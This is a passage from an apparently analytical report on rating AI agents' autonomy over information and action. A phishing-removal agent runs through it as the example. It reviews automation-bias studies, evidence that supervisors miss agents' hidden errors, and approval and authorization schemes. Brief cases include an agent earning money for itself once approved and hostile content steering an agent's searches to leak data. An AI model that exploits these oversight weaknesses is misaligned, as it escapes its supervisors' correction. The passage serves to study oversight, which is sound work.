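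The finding contradicts the meta-analysis less than it seems to. Clearing an aircraft normally took two clicks, one to establish contact and one to issue the clearance, and the action aid removed only the second. Students still chose every aircraft themselves. With a comparable phishing tool, an administrator would select a dangerous message and the tool would remove every copy of it from the company's mailboxes. The administrator would still make the choice, which is the part the 2014 analysts consider important.

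The automation in this study also never failed. It switched off while the students were still working, so the results show how well people adapt to changes of control but not whether they notice a mistake.

### Automation bias

Supervisors of AI agents often face mistakes rather than breakdowns. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of properly weighing the available evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out.

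Manzey and colleagues also tested this with their life-support simulation. After a long run of correct diagnoses, all three aids misidentified one fault. The researchers had warned students that the aids were not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis misled 43% of students whose aid only diagnosed faults, 50% of those whose aid also recommended actions and 36% of those whose aid carried them out. The differences were not significant. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

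So an aid that only supplied information could lead nearly half of its users to order the wrong repair. The experiment can't rule out a moderate difference between the aids, because the percentages represent only six, seven and five students. But it shows that an aid can affect a person's decision even when the action is left to that person.

Of the 18 students who made this mistake, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it went through them at their usual speed. The researchers describe this as looking without seeing. If this also happens when people supervise AI agents, a record that an administrator opened the evidence before approving a deletion does little to show that the administrator took it in.

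A second experiment, with 88 students, used only the aid that carried out actions. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had checked and seen. They identified three ways people come to accept a wrong diagnosis. Some do not check everything, some see the contradiction but trust the aid anyway, and some look at the evidence without taking it in.

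In the second experiment, seeing the aid fail also affected people more than seeing it work. In earlier experiments with the same task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept one without proper checks. An administrator's training could easily include some of the phishing agent's mistakes.

Other experiments did find a difference between stages. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which airline pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also gave instructions for responding. Pilots performed worse with either aid when it was wrong, but their performance fell further with the one that gave instructions. A 2007 study of military command decisions had a similar result, with performance falling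 most when an aid recommended one specific option. Kaber and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which people using unreliable automation did better when it gave them information than when it gave them decisions.

Together, these studies make it likely that a wrong recommendation misleads people more than wrong information does, even though the life-support experiment found no difference. The pilots are especially relevant to the dispute about professionals because they were experts in a realistic simulator. The meta-analysis's figure for performance after a failure (−.34) covers only complete breakdowns, so it excludes the pilots' difficulty with wrong advice.

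A phishing agent that only recommends deletions can therefore cause both kinds of error. The administrator may delete a harmless message because the agent listed it (an error of commission) or miss a dangerous one because the agent didn't list it (an error of omission). Requiring approval for deletions does not prevent the errors of omission.

### Supervising language-model agents

The aids in these experiments were much easier to check than a modern agent. The life-support simulation had nine possible faults, and a student could usually verify a diagnosis from two to four readings. An agent may read hundreds of messages before it recommends anything, then explain its recommendation in fluent prose. The older results suggest what might go wrong for an agent's supervisor, but not how often.

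Recent experiments show that people also miss agents' mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the problem, and some had the evidence but misread it. These failures are similar to those in the life-support simulation, although here participants had to decide what to test instead of opening a known set of readings.

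Better displays may not be enough to make supervision more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With an ordinary log of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had important consequences. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve, so confidence is a poor guide to whether supervision is working.

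*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the finished output, and that they need to supervise while the agent is running. The two experiments support the first claim, but the second needs separate evidence because people can also miss errors when they watch each step.

None of these studies shows whether automating action makes supervision worse than automating information does, because none of them compared the two. *Looks Fine to Me* varied the quality of the agent's work, and the studies of displays varied how people saw the agent's steps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used websites designed to manipulate their users, and compared people working alone with people overseeing Operator, a web-browsing agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared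 three ways of deciding which actions an agent may take.

The phishing agent would suit an experiment that does vary it. Three groups of administrators could work with the same agent and the same hidden mistakes. For the first group, the agent would only present evidence about each message. For the second, it would also recommend a response, and for the third, it would quarantine messages itself and report what it had done. Researchers could count the mistakes each group caught, then switch the agent off and see how well each group protected the mailboxes by hand. A fourth group, with an agent that acts freely but sees only reported messages, would test the comparison missing from all 18 older experiments.

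## Which scales for AI agents separate the two?

Most scales for AI agents don give information and action separate levels of autonomy. Some use a single level for everything an agent does. Others add a second scale for what the agent can change, so they can describe an agent that reads freely but can't change anything. Only a matrix from Lenny Zeltser, the security specialist behind the phishing example, separately sets how freely an agent may read and how freely it may delete.

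Of the two phishing agents from the NASA profile, the searching agent reads every mailbox but needs approval to change anything, and the confined agent quarantines reported messages on its own. A scale that separates the two kinds of autonomy should rate the searching agent higher for information and the confined agent higher for action.

### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five user roles with a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

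| Level | User's role | What happens to the research request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent agree on a plan and divide the work. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work but asks which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. The user can request changes but may not be able to take over. |
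| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and datasets. It stops when it needs a password, for example, or to confirm the format of the report. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read its activity log and switch it off. |

Everything in this example is information work, even at level 5, where the agent searches the web, downloads public datasets, runs calculations and writes a report for the user. An agent that made payments without asking would also be at level 5. Level 5 therefore means that nobody has to approve the agent's steps, but it doesn't indicate whether those steps change anything.

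As the levels rise in the research example, the agent mostly gains autonomy over information. At level 1 the user decides what to search for, and by level 4 the agent decides which datasets to trust.

Level 1 requires approval before action, and level 4 requires it for consequential actions. The two levels differ in who does the planning. If an administrator tells the phishing agent which mailboxes to check and approves each deletion, that agent is at level 1. The searching agent also needs approval for each deletion, but it is at level 4 because it plans its own investigation. The two agents are therefore three levels apart even though they have the same autonomy over action.

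The confined agent is at level 5, because nobody has to be involved once a reported message reaches it. The scale therefore ranks it above the searching agent, which can read the whole company's mail.

Feng and colleagues warn that agents at the top two levels may pose similar risks. A level 4 agent that can earn money for itself once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click. They leave open how to stop users from approving everything without thinking, and how an agent can tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

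They also propose "autonomy certificates". A government institute, nonprofit or company would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent gained, say, a tool for changing a database. The certificate would be more informative than the level alone, because its list of tools would show whether an agent at level 5 can only search or can also make payments.

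### A separate scale for effects

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe an agent with four scores. One is for autonomy and another is for "efficacy", which is how much the agent can affect its environment. The other two cover the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can do. The six levels of autonomy are an adaptation of the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles:

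- A.0: the system acts only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates.
- A.1: it does one task automatically, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- A.2: it does a range of tasks, but the principal has to stay ready to take over.
- A.3: it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- A.4: it does every task on its own in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
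- A.5: it does every task without oversight.

Efficacy combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment they occur in. In a simulated environment, such as a computer game, the effects stay inside the simulation. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who interpret or act on its output. In a physical environment, it acts directly on material things.

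| Environment | No effects (the agent only observes) | Constrained effects | Intermediate effects | Comprehensive effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

An agent that only observes scores E.0 everywhere. If it also scored A.5 for autonomy, it would watch without supervision and change nothing, so the two scales together can describe high autonomy over information with low autonomy over action.

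But few useful agents would stay at E.0, the scale's observation-only column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2, although it could not act online, because its answers influence what people think and decide. By the same reasoning, a phishing agent that only reports suspicious messages to an administrator also scores above zero. It would stay at E.0 only if nobody used its reports, and then there would be little reason to run it. Counting advice as an effect is reasonable, because people in the automation experiments often followed wrong diagnoses.

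Their suggested measure of effects, "empowerment", would count autonomy over information as if it were an effect on the world. Empowerment is an agent's ability to influence its own future inputs through its actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They expect it to be close to zero for an agent that only observes, but this doesn't hold for an agent that chooses what to observe. The searching agent determines what it will see next each time it opens a mailbox, so it could have considerable empowerment without altering any messages.

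The three environments also have no obvious place for changes to software. Quarantining an email is not a simulation, does not depend on a person and does not move a material object. In the closest precedent, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools an E.3, partly because it can act by calling other software directly. On that basis, the confined agent gets E.3. The searching agent gets E.2 because an administrator has to decide before anything happens.

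For autonomy, the searching agent fits A.3 because it needs the administrator for critical decisions, and the confined agent fits A.4 because it handles every reported message on its own. Neither score shows which agent is free to choose what it reads. This matters because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat efficacy as a rough guide to risk, but an agent that works out colleagues' salaries from shared documents can do harm with very little efficacy.

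### Rating autonomy from code

An agent's code can show how much oversight its developers built in. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) developed a way to rate agents by reading that code instead of running them, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of an agent doing damage during the test. They tried it on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They rate two attributes of an agent's possible impact and three of its oversight, each on three levels.

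| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Running any code it writes |
| Environment (impact) | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration (oversight) | A fixed sequence of interactions | A flexible sequence with a limit | No limit |
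| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

A rater can find some of these levels by looking for particular settings in the code. AutoGen, for example, has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". This setting can mislead a rater when an application contains several agents, because one may consult the user while the others, which do most of the work, never do. A rater who only reads the code will also miss behaviour that appears only when an agent is running.

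The scheme separates impact from oversight, but it doesn't distinguish autonomy over information from autonomy over action. A tool that fetches web pages and a tool that deletes emails both count as ready-made tools, so either one puts an agent at the middle level for actions. Limiting internet access lowers the environment rating, but it restricts both what an agent can read and where it can send data.

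Cihon and colleagues come close to the missing distinction when they discuss the limits of their ratings. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several ways of retrieving information is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click, and answer that it might depend on which kinds of action require approval. Separate levels make the comparison easier. The agent that retrieves information freely has more autonomy over information, and which agent has more autonomy over action depends on what each may change without asking.

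The searching agent has the same mixture of freedom and approval. Cihon and colleagues put applications with mixed settings at the middle level for human involvement, so the searching agent is at that level, while the confined agent is at the higher one. Both phishing agents get the same middle rating for actions if they use only ready-made tools.

### Reading and writing on one axis

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) combines the user roles from Feng and colleagues with a five-level scale of agency. One difference is that a human observer at the top autonomy level can intervene, rather than only switch the agent off. The levels of agency describe what the agent can reach and change:

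- Level 1: it works only with material that someone supplies.
- Level 2: it uses safe local tools, such as one that checks a form for missing fields.
- Level 3: it can read outside sources but not change them.
- Level 4: it can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as creating a draft record.
- Level 5: it can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

This scale can describe an agent with high autonomy over information and no power to act. The paper calls such an agent an "autonomous monitor" and gives the example of one that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It has autonomy level 5 and agency level 3. Posting to a dashboard is technically a change, but the agent cannot alter any official record.

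The reverse case doesn't fit because each level of agency typically includes the abilities of the levels below it. An agent at level 4 can make reversible changes and, by default, also read outside sources. The confined agent can quarantine messages but cannot search for them, so its rating of 4 suggests an ability it doesn't have.

A similar problem arises with an agent that has both abilities but needs approval for only one. The searching agent has agency level 5, because it can delete messages permanently, and autonomy level 4, because it needs approval for consequential actions. An agent that needed approval to delete messages and could access only the administrator's own mailbox would get the same scores.

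The paper calls autonomy and agency orthogonal, in that a developer can choose any combination of them, but also coupled, in that some combinations are unwise. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its developer should limit it to tasks it can handle reliably alone. The paper draws curves joining equally workable combinations, but they are sketches to aid reasoning and are not based on data.

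By this argument, reducing what an agent can do may justify asking for approval less often. One of the paper's six design tactics, "write staging", holds a change in a draft or pending state until someone confirms it. The phishing agent's quarantine has much the same effect. It replaces a change at agency level 5 with one at level 4, so an administrator may be comfortable with less supervision.

But it is not always obvious whether a change is easy to undo. In one of the paper's examples, an agent classifies documents arriving at a public body and emails each to the responsible department. It sends a document without approval when the classifier's confidence is high and refers it to an expert when confidence is low. The paper rates the emails as reversible, partly because the recipients can correct a mistake. That is reasonable for an ordinary invoice sent to the wrong department, but if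 the document contains someone's medical history, forwarding it to the right department does not undo the disclosure.

Huang avoids the cumulative levels by treating read-only, write-only and read/write as three separate categories. Each can have low, medium or high agency, which makes nine combinations. Huang uses "agency" to mean something closer to autonomy. At low agency, a human takes part in most or all decisions. At medium agency, humans oversee only high-risk operations, and at high agency they review the agent's actions afterwards.

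The confined agent fits write-only with high agency well, because staff choose its inputs. An autonomous monitor fits read-only with high agency. But the read/write category still has only one agency level for reading and writing together. The searching agent would have medium agency in that category, and so would an agent that needed approval to open confidential files but could quarantine messages freely.

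### Authority that depends on evidence

The scales so far describe how much autonomy an agent has, but not what should entitle it to that autonomy. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, links the two in a system that can raise or lower an agent's authority while it is running. An appendix has a five-level scale for agents that trade on financial markets:

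| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Observe |
| A1 | Analyse and recommend |
| A2 | Act after approval |
| A3 | Act within set limits |
| A4 | Delegate to other agents |

Shajari presents this scale as specific to trading. Its early levels cover information and its later ones cover action, much like the older four-stage model, but it puts observing and acting on a single scale. An agent at A0 may be free to observe everything or only one price feed, and an agent at A3 may choose its own data or receive all of it from someone else.

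Delegation also fits poorly at the top of a scale because it can increase either kind of autonomy. An agent that asks ten others to search public records has delegated a lot without changing anything, while an agent that never delegates could still delete records. Delegation makes more sense as a separate permission.

Shajari's wider system does treat it separately. The level of autonomy is one of eleven parts of an agent's authority. The others include the actions the agent may take, the resources it may use, the value of its transactions, its right to delegate and the approvals it needs. A full description can therefore be much more precise than a level from A0 to A4.

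To get from evidence to authority, the system works through several steps:

1. A person or organisation sets a ceiling, which is the most that the agent may ever do.
2. The system checks each piece of evidence about the agent, such as a test result. The evidence must still be valid, and it must apply to the present conditions.
3. Evidence that passes both checks can support a claim, such as "this trading strategy is safe".
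4. A policy determines how much authority the supported claims justify. The result can be anything up to the ceiling but never above it.

The distinction between valid and applicable evidence is the most useful part. Suppose a test shows that the confined phishing agent almost never quarantines a genuine message written in English, so the company's policy lets it work without approval. The company then takes over a French-speaking firm. The evidence is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the new firm's mail. The policy could require approval again for those messages, even though the agent hasn't changed.

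Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that developers tested in calm markets. If prices become much more volatile than in the test, the system may limit the agent to smaller trades, require human approval or allow only recommendations.

A change in an agent's authority must also apply to actions that have been authorised but not yet carried out. The system therefore numbers each version of the agent's authority. Suppose it authorises an order under version 41, and the agent's trading limit falls while the order is in a queue. The version becomes 42, and the software that controls access to the broker rejects the order, which then needs a new authorisation under the current limit.

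Expanding authority is harder than reducing it. Before the system allows a request it would previously have refused, the evidence has to meet the policy's conditions for promotion. These might include a minimum period of observation, tests under stress or a person's approval. Reducing authority does not have to meet these conditions, and Shajari suggests that it may be right for demotion to happen faster than promotion.

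Shajari also holds that evidence that an agent analyses well doesn't show that it should act alone. A phishing agent may be excellent at recognising forged senders but still remove the wrong copy of a message, or apply a quarantine to everyone when only one mailbox needed it. A record of good recommendations would support A1, but A3 would need evidence about how the agent carries out changes. This is a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of autonomy even when the same agent has both.

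The system can require authorisation even for gathering information, depending on its effects, including whether it discloses something or uses up resources.

The evidence for the system itself is limited. Shajari tested a trading prototype with a simulated broker, using scenarios designed to exercise particular parts of the prototype, and the agent's authority shrank and recovered as intended. The tests did not cover an agent gradually earning more authority or compare the system with other well-designed ways of updating permissions. The system also can't respond to a change that nobody has observed. If no one tells it that the company has started receiving mail in French, the phishing agent keeps its old authority.

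### A level for each kind of action

Zeltser's matrix, which he described for SANS in August 2026, doesn't try to give the whole agent a level. It divides what an agent does into five classes according to what a mistake could cost:

- Read: a mistake leaves the data unchanged but may expose it.
- Write: someone may be able to reverse the mistake, at a cost.
- Send: nobody can take the message back.
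- Spend: the agent may use up a budget before anyone notices.
- Delete: the loss may be permanent.

Each class has its own level of autonomy. At level 0 (manual), a person does the work. At level 1 (advisory), the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out. At level 2 (supervised), the AI acts after a person approves. At level 3 (conditional), it acts within set limits and a person handles the exceptions. At level 4 (independent), it acts alone and a person reviews its work afterwards.

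Five levels for each of five classes allow 3,125 combinations, compared with five on a single scale. Most will never be useful, but the phishing agent shows why the extra detail helps. Its three possible responses belong to different classes, since quarantining a message is a write, notifying a user is a send, and permanently removing a message is a delete. The searching agent has level 4 for reading and level 2 for all three responses. If it proves reliable, an administrator can raise quarantine to level 3 and leave notifications and deletions at level 2.

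The matrix can also give reading a low level, so it can describe restrictions on information that most of the other scales leave out. At level 2, the agent would need approval for each search, as when Anthropic's expense agent asks whether to fetch a policy from a shared drive. At level 0, a person finds all the information and gives it to the agent, as staff do for the confined agent.

The matrix is a practitioner's proposal to help security teams decide what their agents may do. It has practical appeal because the software an agent uses often already has permissions for reading, sending and deleting. It isn't based on an experiment, and there is no particular reason to have five classes rather than some other number.

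The matrix omits analysis. When the agent recommends deleting 40 of 4,000 messages, it also decides, in effect, that no one needs to look at the rest. The matrix would record that the agent can read freely and needs approval to delete, but not that it made this decision. The four-stage model would record the decision under information analysis. A class for reading also doesn't distinguish between a server log and the chief executive's mailbox, so an administrator still has to specify which data the level covers.

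### The phishing agent on every scale

The table applies each scale's wording to the two agents.

| Scale | Searching agent | Confined agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, approver | Level 5, observer |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy A.3, efficacy E.2 | Autonomy A.4, efficacy E.3 |
| Cihon and colleagues | Actions: middle. Human in the loop: middle | Actions: middle. Human in the loop: higher autonomy |
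| *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* | Autonomy 4, agency 5 | Autonomy 5, agency 4 |
| Huang | Read/write, medium agency | Write-only, high agency |
| Shajari | A2 | A3 |
| Zeltser | Read 4; write, send and delete 2 | Read 0; write 4; send and delete 0 |

Some of these scores are debatable. For example, someone could rate the confined agent A.1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale by arguing that it automates only one task and staff do the rest. With the scores given here, the first six scales all rate the confined agent as more autonomous than the searching agent, because they measure autonomy mainly by whether a person has to approve changes. Only Zeltser's matrix shows that each agent is freer than the other in one respect.

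Whether a scale can describe an agent with high autonomy over information and low autonomy over action depends on why the agent's autonomy over action is low. If the agent has no tools for making changes, four of the other scales can describe it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale can combine high autonomy with low efficacy, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* includes an autonomous monitor, and Huang's scale includes read-only agents with high agency. Shajari's A0 and A1 also fit, although they don't specify how freely the agent chooses what to observe.

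Only Zeltser's matrix clearly describes an agent that can make changes but needs approval for them. Administrators need this combination more often, since they usually want the agent to carry out a deletion once someone has approved it. The framework for energy operations has a similar arrangement.

Huang's write-only category and Zeltser's matrix can both describe an agent with low autonomy over information and high autonomy over action. The matrix is more flexible because it can also describe an agent that may search only with approval. Shajari's full description of authority could probably do the same through its resource limits and approval requirements, but the levels from A0 to A4 can't. Feng and colleagues' roles and Cihon and colleagues' code ratings can't reliably express either combination.

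### Do different raters reach the same score?

A scale is of limited use if two people who examine the same agent give it different levels. Of these scales, only the one from Cihon and colleagues comes with figures for agreement between raters. Three researchers each rated ten AutoGen applications, and the paper measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa. Kappa compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

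kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. The overall score was 0.64, which the paper describes as substantial agreement, but scores for individual attributes varied a lot.

| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 |
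| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

Agreement was weakest on what the agent can do, the attribute closest to autonomy over action. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen, so the relevant code is hard to find and assess.

The low kappa for actions, 0.30, may also reflect how similar the applications were. After discussing their scores, the raters put eight of the ten at the highest level for actions and two at the middle level. If their individual scores had the same distribution, two raters would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that they actually agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for orchestration, where the scores were more spread out, gives about 80%. These estimates are rough because they use the final scores instead of the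 individual ones, but they suggest that the raters may not have found actions much harder to judge than orchestration. A more varied sample would be a better test.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing agents in use, with a procedure they call "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise a user helps a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals, until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level. They have not reported any results from this procedure.

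The procedure can also confuse autonomy with capability. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, but an agent could fail the first round either because its developers require it to stop for approval or because it works alone and does the job badly. In the second case, the procedure would give a lower level to an agent that nobody supervises. An anti-phishing agent that deletes messages without asking and is wrong about half of them has a great deal of autonomy, and a rating that suggested otherwise would be dangerous.

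The other scales have even less evidence behind them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems themselves as illustrations, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* leaves empirical validation to future work, and Shajari tested software, not raters. The closest evidence for a division like Zeltser's comes from Stein, who checked how often people agreed with a language model's classification of agent tools. But that classification covered what a tool is for, which is easier to judge than how freely an agent may use it.

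Raters using Zeltser's matrix would probably agree that the searching agent can read without approval. They might disagree about whether a quarantine that erases messages after 30 days is a write or a delete. An administrator who classified it as a write could let the agent quarantine messages without approval, and any mistake that nobody noticed within 30 days would become permanent.

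## Can an agent gather information without acting?

An agent can gather information without changing anything, but only under conditions that software often fails to meet. Zeltser's matrix puts reading in a separate class because a mistaken read leaves the data unchanged. This is true of a stored copy of a message but may not be true of a live web page, because the site receives a request each time someone opens the page and can act on that request.

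### Actions that change what a person knows

The usual starting point is a study of Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill complete rows. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) call an action pragmatic if its main function is to bring the player physically closer to the goal, and epistemic if its main function is to make the player's thinking easier, faster or more reliable.

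Players sometimes slide a shape to the nearest wall and back to its original column before dropping it, which achieves nothing as a move in the game. Kirsh and Maglio think the player is checking the column by counting squares from the wall. Players do this more often when the shape has further to fall and they are more likely to misjudge the column. Intermediate players normally dropped a shape from an average of about 13 squares up, but from about 19 when they had gone to the wall first. For experts, the averages were about 16 and 20.

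Ordinary planning methods can't explain why a player moves the piece to the wall and back, because they treat the game before and after as the same state. Kirsh and Maglio suggest giving each state a physical part and an informational part. The move then takes the player from "column 4, unsure" to "column 4, sure", so it may be worth the time.

This definition classifies an action by its purpose, so an epistemic action can still have effects. Kirsh and Maglio's epistemic actions are all physical, and the shape keeps falling while the player checks the column, which leaves the player less time. When the phishing agent opens a suspicious link to see where it leads, the visit is epistemic by this definition even if it confirms to the sender that the address is in use, so separate effects needs a stricter test than purpose.

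### The control-and-measurement model

Decision theory offers a model that separates observing from other actions. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of choosing step by step under uncertainty, the agent picks an action in each state, and the chance of each possible next state depends only on the present state and that action. Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, split the action into a control action, such as giving a patient a drug, and a choice of whether to observe the state. An agent that observes sees the state exactly but incurs a cost, while an agent that doesn't has to infer the state from what it saw earlier. In intensive care, one of their examples, a laboratory test helps a doctor choose a treatment but uses labour and materials.

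Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, use the same model. The control action, *a*, affects the environment, and the measurement, *m*, affects only what the agent observes. If *s* is the present state and *s′* the next one, the condition for separate effects is:

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *m*) = P(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

The condition means that each possible next state has the same probability whether or not the agent looks. For the phishing agent, the state could be the contents of every mailbox, the control action could be deleting or keeping a message, and the measurement could be opening it. The condition holds if opening the message doesn't change what the mailboxes later contain, as long as the agent makes the same choice about deleting it either way.

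Some physical systems come close to gathering information without acting. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that in controlled sensing, such as with radars and sensor networks, the action affects what the sensor picks up but not how the target moves. This depends on the target not noticing, since a pilot who detects a radar may turn away.

Even when measuring and acting have separate effects, the best choice of action can depend on the cost of measuring. Krale and colleagues' method picks the control action as if the agent were about to learn the true state at no cost, and only then decides whether a measurement is worth its cost. This saves a lot of computation, but the method can choose badly when the action that looks slightly better leads to outcomes the agent must measure to tell apart, while a nearly equal action needs no measurement.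 They prove that the resulting loss is never more than the cost of measuring at every step. If each measurement costs 1 and each step counts for 90% of the one before, that limit is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) drop the condition. They model a health app that encourages people to exercise. The app can send a nudge (a control action) or a survey about the user's commitment to being active (a measurement). Surveys help the app choose its nudges, but frequent surveys burden people and may make them less engaged. The next state therefore depends on the measurement as well as the control action. Gao and colleagues show that measuring can be worthwhile despite these delayed effects.

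Nam and colleagues count the power that a phone's sensors use as a cost of observing, while Gao and colleagues count a robot's battery drain as a change in the world, because a robot with less power can't explore as far. Both choices are reasonable, so whether a read has effects depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. A search that costs a company a penny can be modelled as a cost. A search that uses up the month's quota just before an attack limits what the phishing agent can do next, so the remaining quota belongs in the state.

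### How software breaks the condition

Ordinary software violates the condition in at least four ways. The table gives an example of each for the phishing agent, with an alternative that has fewer effects.

| Kind of read | Example | What changes | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request that triggers a change | Opening a link that confirms a subscription | An account on the other site | Examine the link without opening it |
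| A query that reveals interest | Visiting a site that an attacker runs | What the attacker knows | Check a list of dangerous sites that the company already holds |
| Heavy reading | Searching ten thousand mailboxes on Monday morning | The speed of the mail server for everyone else | Search more slowly, or at night |
| A request that carries data | Putting a customer's complaint into a public search engine | Who holds the customer's information | Search only for general terms |

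By convention, an ordinary request for a web page shouldn't change anything important, but the site's developers decide what it does. For example, a password-reset link may work only once, so if the phishing agent opens a genuine one to check it, the employee who requested it can no longer use it. The agent may not be able to tell this from the link's appearance, and neither may a harness that has to classify requests as reads.

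Queries that reveal interest change what somebody else knows, even though they change nothing in the company's own systems. An attacker who learns that someone is investigating may switch to another site before the administrator can block the first. Kirsh and Maglio's pair of states doesn't include this effect because it covers only the player's information, which is enough for a game with one player.

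Gathering information can overload a system or a person when many small requests add up. Opening one mailbox has no noticeable effect on a mail server, just as one survey barely burdens the user of a health app. An administrator who approved each search separately could find every one reasonable and still end up with a slow server.

A request that carries data both retrieves information and sends it. Every web search sends its search terms to another company, so an agent that can search the web can disclose information even if it can't send email. The risk is greater if hostile content can influence what the agent searches for.

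Reading a stored copy avoids all four problems as long as the store is inside the company and can handle the load, but it still changes what information the agent holds. In the formal models, an agent's knowledge is a "belief", a set of probabilities for the possible states, and is not part of the environment. This is reasonable for a patient's blood test, where the concern is the patient's health, but less so for confidential data, where the concern is who has the information. After the agent reads a private message, a copy may remain in its conversation history or the harness's logs, even if the employee later deletes the original.

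### What a check is worth

Suppose the phishing agent finds a message with a 0.2 probability of being malicious. Leaving a malicious message in the mailbox causes an average loss of 100, and deleting a good one causes a loss of 50. Deleting a malicious message or leaving a good one causes no loss.

Without a further check, leaving the message has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100, or 20. Deleting it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 50, or 40, so leaving it is the better choice. A perfect check would show whether to delete the message, which would reduce the expected loss to zero. The check is therefore worth 20.

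If nobody may delete the message, it stays regardless of what the check shows. The expected cost is 20 with or without the check, so the check has no value for this decision. It could still help with another decision, such as whether to warn the employee.

Information can be valuable to an agent that can't act on it alone, as long as someone else can act on it. The searching agent from the NASA profile can't delete without approval, but an administrator can approve, so its investigations keep their value. The investigations lose some of that value if the administrator doesn't always respond. If the administrator deletes only three-quarters of the malicious messages that the agent identifies, the expected loss from the remaining quarter is 0.05 × 100, or 5, and the check is worth 15.

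Real checks are imperfect. Suppose one catches 90% of malicious messages but also flags 10% of good ones, and the administrator deletes whatever it flags. The expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2 from missed attacks and 0.08 × 50 = 4 from wrongly deleted messages. The total is 6, so this check is worth 14.

Some checks have no value even when the agent is allowed to delete the message. Under these assumptions, the agent should delete the message only if the probability that it is malicious is above one in three. Learning that the sender's address is a week old might raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.3, but the agent should still leave the message.

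Making an action easier to undo can also lower the value of reading. If the company uses a quarantine, and wrongly quarantining a good message causes a loss of only 5, then quarantining without a check has an expected loss of 0.8 × 5, or 4. Even a perfect check can reduce that loss by at most 4. An administrator who introduces a good quarantine may therefore have less reason to let the agent search widely, at least for handling individual messages.

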